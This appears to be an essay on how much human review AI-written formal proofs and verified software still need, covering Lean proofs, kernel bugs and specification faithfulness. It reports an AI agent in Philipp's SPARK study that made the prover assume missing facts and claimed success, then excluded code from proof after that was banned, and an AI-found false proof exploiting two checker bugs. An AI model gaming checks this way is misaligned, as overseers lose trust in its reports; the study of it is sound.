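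The release contains five main theorems, all checked by the same software. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis uses Mathlib's definition, but the release supplies its own statements for the other four, so people had to read those afresh. Rubinstein published an explanation of why these statements have the intended meaning. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause and finds that small details matter. Two of the statements cover only zeros with real part greater than 0, and they would be false if they included zeros with real part exactly 0, because some L-functions have zeros there.

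These new statements take up only about twenty lines, so vetting them was still a small job. Other theorems need thousands of lines of new definitions before anyone can state them. Even short statements need volunteers to review them, and the Riemann hypothesis attracted an unusual amount of help. When Buzzard wrote on the Xena Project blog about OpenAI's October papers, nobody had yet run the recommended tests systematically on many of them, more than a month after mathematicians had begun to raise concerns about unread AI proofs.

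### The objection that nobody understands the proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that a certificate leaves out much of what makes a proof valuable. For most of history, mathematicians could not prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, which they could then share. A reader could also, in principle, go through the whole argument without relying on anyone's word. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

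The point about taking someone's word is weaker than the point about ideas. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download the exported proof and check it again, so they don't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. They do have to trust the software, but De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs also contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often rely on colleagues in fields they don't know well. The certificate gives very strong grounds for believing that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it doesn't explain why it is true.

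Mathematicians have begun to look for that explanation. On November 24, three of them proposed the GRH Polymath, an open online collaboration of the kind mathematicians have used since 2009. Torres's *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked* (2026) lists its four goals: to coordinate efforts to check and simplify the proof, to produce a version people can read, to sort out the related literature, and to study the proof's new mathematics.

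*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide that appeared almost immediately, roughly outlines the argument in three steps. The first uses advanced number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push those sums past the limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2. Experts understand the last two steps well, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the first.

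Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a longer guide, which had reached 265 pages by November 22. The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the main ideas to take years.

### Whether understanding can wait

People who favor machine verification can reply that it is useful to know a result is true even before mathematicians understand why. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that needed only the ordinary hypothesis became established theorems as soon as its proof was certified, whether or not their authors understood that proof.

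Some researchers already treat verifying a proof and explaining it as separate steps. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, described mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing an explanation that people could follow. If this becomes normal, mathematicians will need another reason to write the explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit traditionally given to proofs of open problems.

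Cohn doubts that people can simply ask mathematicians for answers without the reasons, because people who lack crucial understanding often cannot work out what they need to ask. This is a serious problem for Miranda's division of labor, in which humans choose the right question. It matters little for the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann posed more than 160 years ago, but more when people have to decide what to ask next.

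Software engineers could face the same difficulty. An engineer who has never looked at how a program works may be able to judge its 25-line specification but struggle to write a new one when the program has to do something different.

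## How much people must still check in machine-verified mathematics

Experts could vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance because it was short and used definitions already in Mathlib. Many theorems lack those advantages, and for some, people would have to read thousands of lines of code to learn exactly what a machine has proved.

### Statements that need thousands of lines

On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard gives two examples from November 2026 that are far longer than the two lines of Fermat's Last Theorem.

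The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. It says, roughly, which topological features of such a shape come from smaller shapes inside it that polynomial equations also define. A formal statement of the conjecture proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, or over 200 pages at 50 lines a page.

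The other is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The written proof takes tens of thousands of pages. The AI startup Axiom Math announced a formal proof in which the statement was a few lines long, but its file imported more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

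Some of the statements people must check are short. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count nine lines in OpenAI's statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function and related functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8 (*On mass-produced math*).

| Theorem or conjecture | Code to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 lines |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 9 lines |
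| The four new statements in Alpöge's release | about 20 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 lines |

The last two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 5,600 lines exclude nearly 98 percent of the imported code, while the 10,000 may include proofs that a reader could skip.

If an expert can judge 100 lines of definitions an hour, which is only a guess, reviewing the definitions in the classification would take 56 hours. That is more than the 40 hours that the capacity arithmetic allowed for reviewing a whole paper without machine help, but still far less work than refereeing the written proof, which no single person had fully understood. While formalizing the classification, Axiom also found 96 minor errors that referees had missed in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly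 column on AI and mathematics.

The same column reported that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations. This doesn't contradict Buzzard, because experts can be satisfied without reading every definition. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a proof can exist even if the definitions are too broad. If the definition of one infinite family were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be easy to prove and almost worthless. Someone still has to read the definitions to check that they aren't too broad.

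If 56 later theorems reused the 5,600 lines, the time spent reading those lines would average one hour per theorem. People therefore have the most to read in areas that Mathlib does not yet cover, and tests of AI tend to avoid those areas. Lean's developers, who run the benchmark lean-eval, ask for problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. High scores on such problems are little help in estimating how long people would take to review a result like the classification.

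### What came with OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October 2026 release is the largest collection of AI-written mathematics that people could check in this way. Reports of how much of it came with Lean code range from 22 to 45 percent, partly because they count different things. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article from Actu Alt Plus, reports that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 papers, or 22 percent, at the release. If each verified paper addressed a different problem, they would cover 44 percent of the 372 problems. This is consistent with Leech and colleagues' count of complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the problems.

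The numbers also grew. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add formalizations as the company obtained them. By November 12, Buzzard put the share of papers with "some Lean code" at around 45 percent and the number of theorems with code at 290. Since 45 percent of 722 is 325, these figures don't quite agree either, perhaps because several papers can share one piece of code.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and Buzzard had the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive, but it is not the conjecture. Without these cases, about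 252 theorems remain, or 35 percent of the number of papers. This may be why Quanta Magazine wrote that about a third of the results had formal proofs.

A reader who knows Lean can usually spot a mismatch this large by comparing the two statements. But four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the written ones. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis had received the most attention. Someone outside OpenAI had replicated the check of its proof, and its nine-line statement uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error. Many of the other papers still lacked systematic checks in mid-November, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

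At an hour each, one person could have read 290 statements in about seven working weeks. If one statement in ten had taken 20 hours instead, the job would have taken one person 21 weeks, or a team of ten just over two. But the results span 17 disciplines, and each statement needs a reader who knows both Lean and the field. Nobody was assigned to find such readers, so the delay does not prove that there were too few of them.

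The papers without Lean code need a full review. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these results "could have issues." OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. This is consistent with formalization catching mistakes, but a single error is very weak evidence.

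### A different proof of the same theorem

The faulty polynomial proof showed that Lean can verify a theorem without verifying the written argument for it. The same gap appears in OpenAI's proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can start out smooth and break down after a finite time. OpenAI released a written paper and Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues found at least two places where the Lean proof departs from the paper.

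In the clearer example, the paper takes a smooth function F on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and solves for a function whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper's estimate uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the estimate in the Lean code uses m + 5.

Both arguments split F into waves, each with a frequency k. With four extra derivatives, each wave's contribution shrinks like 1/|k|⁴. Undoing the derivative can multiply this by |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum over all r is finite. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that requires 1/|k|⁴ at this stage, so it needs five extra derivatives. The paper's short argument for four derivatives looks sound, but Lean has not checked it.

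The second departure is in the pressure bound that the paper uses to show that two solutions must be identical. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and its proof uses a different method. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

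Such departures result naturally from how AI systems produce formal proofs. A system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the target statement, and it gains nothing by following the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed. Bastounis and colleagues describe comparing the texts manually as "delicate and highly time consuming," although when they asked a chatbot about the two passages, it identified each discrepancy in about three minutes.

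They accept that the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct and do not say that the paper is wrong, so people who need only the theorem can ignore the differences. But machine checking has saved the referee little work for readers who want to use the paper's estimate elsewhere or learn its method, because they need a referee to check the written argument as if the Lean code did not exist.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, would extend human checking to the theorem itself. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he accepts results verified in Lean but regards doing so as an appeal to authority, and claims to know a theorem only after trying to doubt it and failing. Mathematicians have good reason to work this way to sharpen their intuition, but requiring it before they use a theorem would rule out much of what they already take from one another's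 papers.

### A theorem with a missing case

A gap between the formal statement and the claimed theorem is more serious than a change of argument. The usual school method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and computer scientists have spent decades looking for the smallest possible exponent. OpenAI's October release included a proof that an exponent of 9/4 is enough. In a preprint added on November 24, the company says that 9/4 is also the best possible. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that the preprint's theorem covers calculations that use division, but its Lean proof covers only those that do not.

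The missing case does not affect the claim that 9/4 is achievable, because a method that never divides is allowed under either rule. It does affect the claim that nothing faster exists, since a faster method might use division. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division gives little advantage in calculations of this kind, so specialists may be able to fill the gap with a known theorem. Someone would still have to notice the gap, know Strassen's result and confirm that it applies. This may take a specialist only minutes, but most people who can read Lean would not know how to do it.

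### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no software could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines a number without checking that it exists.

The textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, it defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. If the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the statement.

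This happens with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A natural translation into Lean compiles anyway. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets N to 0 and r to 1 and proves the identity. Reviewers of formal statements have to watch for default values like this.

When the polynomials on such a list have at least nine unknowns, no program can decide for every one of them whether N exists. The proof builds on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to tell whether any polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians showed in 1970 that no such method exists. Deciding whether N exists is harder than the halting problem, the task of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to show that faithful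 translation is, in their informal wording, "harder than any computational problem."

This worst-case result rules out a translator that handles every text correctly without ever asking for help, but it doesn't determine how much work a typical translation takes or how often a good translator would need to ask. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it stops, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Mathematicians normally show that an object exists before they use it. If they haven't, a translator could add its existence as an explicit assumption or ask a person about the passage. The theorem is also no reason to prefer human translators, since people have no general method for deciding these cases either.

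Evidence about typical translations is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta said that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 machine-checked declarations. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean experts soon found serious errors. Meta had counted 56 percent of the target statements in one book as formalized, but a reader who looked through them could not find one without a fatal error. AI systems improved greatly over the summer, and experts accepted both Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and Axiom's work, so Meta's failure is a poor guide to current error rates. It does show that a translation can pass every check by Lean and still be useless.

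### Bugs in the kernel

Reading the statement is not enough if the kernel accepts false proofs. In July 2026, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture from Ramana Kumar exposed a flaw in Lean's kernel. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof's code to a short proof of a contradiction, from which Lean could prove anything. According to de Moura, the developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

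The bug involved definitions of new types, which can take parameters. When a type's contents did not use a parameter, the kernel could drop the parameter without checking that it made sense. A meaningless expression in that parameter could then lead to a contradiction. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage checks such parameters, but a program could bypass that stage and send the definition directly to the kernel.

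Kumar's false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. That copy had a bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. It was different from the kernel's bug, and the proof exploited both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), comparator alone did not protect against the kernel bug.

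Running several checkers helps most when their errors are unrelated. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation can fail when an AI system searches for any way to get a proof accepted, because it could combine two bugs, as happened here. Checkers can also make similar mistakes. According to later notes from Lean, Nanoda accepted the false proof that exposed another kernel bug, though the developers believed a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. But lean4lean shared the bug behind the Collatz proof because its programmers had copied that part of the kernel's design. A user is safest with current versions of several checkers whose authors worked separately.

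AI has also helped remove these bugs. The release notes for Lean (2026) record that Patrick Hulin found one earlier in July with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz incident, an OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more, all of which nanoda would have caught. A small group of specialists has to keep doing this work, but it adds nothing to the time a mathematician spends on each theorem.

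### How to measure the human share

Researchers still have to infer the human share of checking from line counts and a few well-known cases. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recommend that projects publish their history of review and human intervention along with the proofs. If those records included the hours experts spent on each statement, others could estimate how much time the next one would need.

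Researchers could start with OpenAI's release by choosing 100 of its formal statements at random and asking two qualified readers to compare each with the written theorem independently and record their time. The researchers could also plant errors of the kinds that AI translators make, such as leaving out part of a theorem, adding an assumption or restricting a parameter. The share of planted errors that the readers missed would show how far to trust their approval.

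If the readers caught every planted error and found no others, the researchers could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the release's formal statements were wrong. If they missed half of the planted errors, that limit would double to about 6 percent. A second group could referee the written papers without the Lean code, to measure how many hours the formal proofs save.

The researchers should report the longest review times as well as the average. If 98 statements took an hour each and two took 56 hours each, as the classification of finite simple groups might, those two would account for more than half of the total review time.

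## How much people must still check in machine-verified software

Faithfulness is harder to judge in software than in mathematics, because people often have nothing settled to compare a specification with. A new theorem can often reuse Mathlib's definitions, but no shared library defines what a payroll system or a hospital booking system should do. Each company has to work this out with its users, who often change their minds after trying the product.

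Cryptography is a partial exception, because public standards define many of its algorithms. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes checking cryptographic code against two shared libraries of formal specifications. Someone who trusts those libraries doesn't have to recheck their definitions for every program.

Software also takes more work to verify when its requirements change. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the computer scientist Donaldson (2026) recalls that the seL4 team needed about a person-year to verify their kernel again after adding one feature. Donaldson lists four problems of scale that have kept formal methods out of most software: proofs were too long, automatic provers struggled with large programs, tools could not handle the quirks of real programming languages, and few teams had the expertise. Donaldson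 expects AI to help a great deal with all of these except automatic proving for large programs, where the limits are mathematical. If AI can also repair proofs after a program changes, new requirements will take much less work. Somebody still has to judge the new specification, and Donaldson thinks reviewing and testing specifications is more important than ever now that AI writes the proofs.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

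Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. Every good sorting routine meets this specification, but so does one that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no elements out of order. A proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that this useless routine meets the specification.

The specification is missing a clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing as often as it did in the input. If the clause required only the same values, a routine given 2, 1, 2 could return 1, 2 and lose an entry. Even the correct clause leaves out some expectations. Someone who sorts bank payments by date may want payments made on the same day to stay in their original order, and any user will want the routine to finish in a reasonable time.

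The compression library described earlier has another gap of this kind, besides the one about file size. Its theorem, as slides from Lean (2026) present it, covers only files that the library's own compressor produced. It doesn't establish what the decompressor will do with a damaged file or one built by an attacker.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together to provide one service, following rules called a protocol to stay in agreement. The developers had proved that their programs followed the protocols. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

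| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified interface code | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

These counts follow the paper's itemized list. One sentence in the paper mentions four tool bugs, but the list contains three.

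The interface code, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk, is usually only a few hundred lines long. Most of its bugs came from assumptions the verified program relied on, for example that the network would never lose a message or deliver it twice. The tool bug in the table was more alarming because it could make any program appear to pass, even one that asserted something false.

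The specification bug in the table shows how hard it can be to spot an omission. IronFleet contained code to ignore repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the standard term for the system's guarantee differently. A reviewer would have needed to know which meaning users had in mind.

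Proof protected the parts it covered. In four widely used unverified systems, developers confirmed 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but Fonseca and colleagues give a good reason for the difference. A bug in verified code can survive only if the specification or the tools also contain a matching mistake. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on the specification and the interfaces, a small part of the system.

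### What the seL4 proof assumes

The developers of seL4 publish a list of what people have to take on trust. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as described, and the kernel manages the processor's memory caches correctly.
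- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing leaks like the one in de Moura's encryption example. They also warn that people could have missed a condition in the virtual memory part of the proof.

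The developers have reviewed by hand the first two items, which total about 1,540 lines, and other people can rely on that review. But the kernel cannot enforce the assumption about devices. According to a message on the seL4 mailing list, whoever builds a system has to check the assumption for that system's own hardware. Even after these checks, users may expect something that no proved property covers, according to the seL4 website.

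Testing of the compression library found a similar weak point in 2026. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow (a kind of memory error) in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. According to a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the library itself. The library's users therefore had to worry about the runtime, which the library's specification did not mention.

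### Security software written by AI agents

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The agents produced cryptographic algorithms, programs for secure connections and a chat client. They also wrote nearly all the specifications and proofs, which a tool called GNATprove checked. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

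The collection has about 78,000 lines of code. GNATprove confirmed all 49,280 of the conditions it had to check, but only some of the simpler algorithms, such as AES encryption, had proofs that they computed the right result. For the quantum-resistant algorithms and the connection protocols, the proofs mainly guaranteed that the program would not overflow, read outside its memory or fail in similar ways while running.

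Two serious defects passed every proof. One was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key. The agent's code always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. Standard test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs) exposed the mistake only when Philipp's checks included the larger versions.

The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Both sides derive encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The connection seemed to start normally because the opening exchange doesn't use the derived keys. The first encrypted message then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. GNATprove didn't catch the error because the specification didn't require the correct order.

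When one agent could not finish a proof, it made GNATprove assume the missing facts and then reported success. The supervisor caught this, which tests might have missed. Philipp banned the trick, but the agent later excluded large amounts of code from proof instead. Software cannot forbid all such exclusions because some code, such as network access code, has to be left out, so a person must judge whether each one is justified.

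Philipp recommends that people compare specifications with the standards, but the study is weak evidence of how well this works, because tests, not such comparisons, found both of the wrong results described above. Its estimate of the time saved is also rough. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer took six weeks to write a similar program and proof. That is a 40-fold reduction, or about 20-fold once Philipp includes the time spent on review and on preparing instructions for the agents. The comparison covers one program and a proof that it runs without errors, so it doesn't show how long it would take to review a complete specification.

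### One person and no proofs to read

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) tracks human time more closely. Over 37 days, Hickey directed five AI agents that produced more than 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean, as well as a verified compiler and a processor design. Hickey read none of the proofs and spent the time on statements, designs and decisions.

Detailed records cover the last 4.86 days, when the agents added 56,951 lines of Lean and Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes. That is about 1,500 lines per hour of human time, far more than anyone could read closely. Hickey averaged 7.7 hours a day, so supervising the agents was a full-time job even without proofs to read. The records don't separate the time spent reading specifications from the rest.

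The project also kept a numbered log of errors, which reached number 256 in two weeks. Lean's kernel and the agents' checks on each other caught mistakes such as claims that went beyond the evidence, outdated citations and flawed formal statements. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. The kernel is designed to reject incorrect proofs, so their absence doesn't show that the formal statements captured the intended meaning. The log also can't include mistakes that everyone missed.

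Hickey acknowledges limits to the results. Only 288 of the 902 storage elements in the first chip design submitted for manufacture came from designs checked in Lean, and AI agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. The project also withdrew its estimate of the added cost of verification after a second measurement changed the figure by a factor of 52. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, and someone with less experience might need more time or miss more errors.

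### Testing a specification with wrong programs

People can also test a specification by planting bugs in a correct program, as in the plan for replacing code review described earlier. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes software that automatically makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and looks for an input on which the old and new versions disagree. The new version's output for that input is wrong, so a good specification should reject it. *SpecRL* (2026) instead has an AI model propose plausible wrong answers, and scores the specification by the share it rejects. One wrong answer, the empty list, would be enough to expose the faulty sorting specification.

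The method also works on larger programs, though it can take many attempts. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disabled parts of IronFleet at random. To find changes equivalent to their own seven-line edit, it needed an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another.

Some omissions still get through. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a program that picks the odd numbers out of a list. One existing method accepted a specification that let the program return them in any order, but a test with a deliberately wrong expected answer exposed the omission. The method can also raise false alarms when a task has several correct answers, because a changed program may return a different correct answer, which the specification should accept.

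A reader can't tell from a score what to fix. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a faulty specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters scored 0.36, and an exact one scored 0.94. A specification that required nothing passed verification, and its score of 0.09 came from a limitation of the prover.

These tests save experts some of the work of imagining what could go wrong, but people still have to read the specification and decide whether each surviving change matters. IronFleet's developers disagreed with Fonseca and colleagues on that last question.

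### Specifications that a computer can run

The clearest specification is often one that a computer cannot run directly. It might require that no route be shorter than the one returned, without giving a way to check this. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each such postcondition (a condition on the output) with a second version that a computer can run, and proves in Lean that the two agree on every valid input. The readable version can then be tested on any number of examples by running the other one.

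AI models wrote specifications in this form for 3,037 programming puzzles. All passed a fixed set of tests and a review by other AI models. Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed then exposed errors in 31 puzzles, or 1 percent. For a benchmark of 300 puzzles, one of the researchers also compared every part with the original description, without help from AI.

Fourteen of the 300 puzzles had specification errors. The human reader alone found nine, proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three. In the nine that only the reader found, Lean had accepted a proof that the two versions agreed, because both contained the same misunderstanding. One of the two errors the reader missed came from omitted parentheses. The formula looked right, but Lean grouped its parts differently than intended, so the specification rejected every answer.

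The proof attempts also give a rough check on the reader, who caught three of the five errors they exposed. If the reader caught the same share of the errors that proof could not expose, the nine found were out of 15, and six remain. Five errors are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the two the reader missed are a reason to have a second person read important specifications.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to write such specifications, and two experts reviewed 100 that had passed every automatic check. Ten were wrong, all because they allowed inputs that the puzzle ruled out. These errors were fairly mild, since the specifications still described the right answer for every permitted input.

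In the 300 puzzles, the reader found no case in which the two versions disagreed, so a reader who has an equivalence proof could reasonably skip the executable version. But that version exists only to make testing possible, so the reader must still read just as much of the original specification. Tests and proofs do help by removing many errors before the reader starts.

### Restating a specification more simply

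Kleppmann suggests having AI translate formal specifications into ordinary language. This would help people who cannot read Lean or SPARK, but the AI may add a usual requirement that the specification lacks. Given the faulty sorting specification, it might well write "the routine sorts the list," which would hide the missing clause.

Hickey uses a safer version of this idea. The AI agents restate each specification in simpler formal terms, and Lean checks that the restatement follows from the original. A restatement can omit something, but it cannot add anything that does not follow from what was proved. For the faulty sorting routine, Lean would reject the claim that the output is a rearrangement of the input, because that does not follow from the output being in order. A reader who finds everything they need in the restatement can skip the longer original. If something is missing, they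 must check whether the original omits it too.

### Deriving the same specification twice

Two teams working from a public standard can write specifications or programs separately and compare them. Experts can then start with the places where the two disagree. Donaldson and colleagues similarly wrote a formal model of some confusing rules in SPIR-V, a language used to program graphics processors. They compared the model with the text of the standard, its test suites, an existing checking program and the judgment of engineers who knew the language. Every disagreement revealed a mistake in at least one of them. The work led to simpler rules, which were adopted into the standard, but experts still had to decide which source was wrong.

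Philipp suggests having separate AI agents derive programs and tests from the same standard, which would now be cheap. In the SPARK project, an agent that misread the standard could make the same mistake in both its code and its tests. Separate agents would help only to the extent that they misread different things, and agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. If two versions of 100 requirements differ on ten, experts can settle those ten quickly, but they will have no reason to check the other 90, which would include any errors the versions share.

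Philipp also proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications. Experts would read each specification once and every project could reuse it, as mathematicians reuse Mathlib. This could save more reading than any other aid, but only for products that follow a standard.

### Specifications in real systems

Most benchmarks for AI-written specifications and proofs use small puzzles, so they understate how much people must read in practice. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from verified operating systems, storage systems and other real projects written in the programming language Rust. The average task came with 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in three earlier benchmarks. In one project, which manages groups of computers, the average was 2,037 lines.

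Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, proved 94 percent of the tasks, so the length of the specifications did not stop AI from writing the proofs. At 100 lines an hour, the rate guessed earlier for mathematical definitions, a person would need about five hours to read 498 lines and about 20 hours to read 2,037.

People would not have to spend that long on every task, because tasks from the same project share many definitions. As in mathematics, they can also skip anything that is only a step in a larger proof, such as the specifications of internal functions. The rest takes less time if other experts have already reviewed much of it, but they may have reviewed very little of what a new product with its own requirements needs.

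## How many qualified reviewers there are, and how fast their load grows

Each specification or theorem takes a few hours to read, so whether reviewers are in short supply depends on how many people can do the reading. Machine learning is a good place to start counting because its main conferences publish how many submissions and reviewers they have. Few of these submissions come with a machine-checked proof, so reviewers must judge both whether the claims are correct and whether they matter.

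### Reviews per reviewer

The International Conference on Learning Representations received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each (ICLR, 2026).

The number of reviews per paper depends on which papers are counted. Dividing the total number of reviews by all valid submissions gives 3.9. Dividing it by the 13,763 papers that ICLR accepted or rejected gives 5.5, but this is probably too high, because authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, many of them likely after seeing the reviews.

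The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is about the same size. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 21,575 valid submissions to the main track and 20,518 reviewers, or roughly one reviewer per paper. It doesn't give the number of reviews, but reviewers would have written an average of 3.2 each if every paper received three, or 4.2 if every paper received four.

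These averages look manageable. If a review takes three hours, which is only a guess, a reviewer with 4.2 papers spends about 13 hours on them. Doing this for three conferences a year would take about one working week. Finding enough people with good judgment is the harder problem.

### Why the pool grows with the papers

In *Let Papers Flow*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected counts of papers and reviewers for ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They want conferences to give the first pass of reviewing to AI, so they have a reason to emphasize the strain on human reviewers, but most of their counts come from the conferences. The table adds the 2026 figures from ICLR's fact sheet. The last column is the average number of reviews per reviewer if every paper gets three reviews.

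| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 2.4 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 1.9 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 2.7 |
| ICML 2024 | 9,473 | 7,474 | 3.8 |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 10,943 | 3.3 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 3.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 3.2 |

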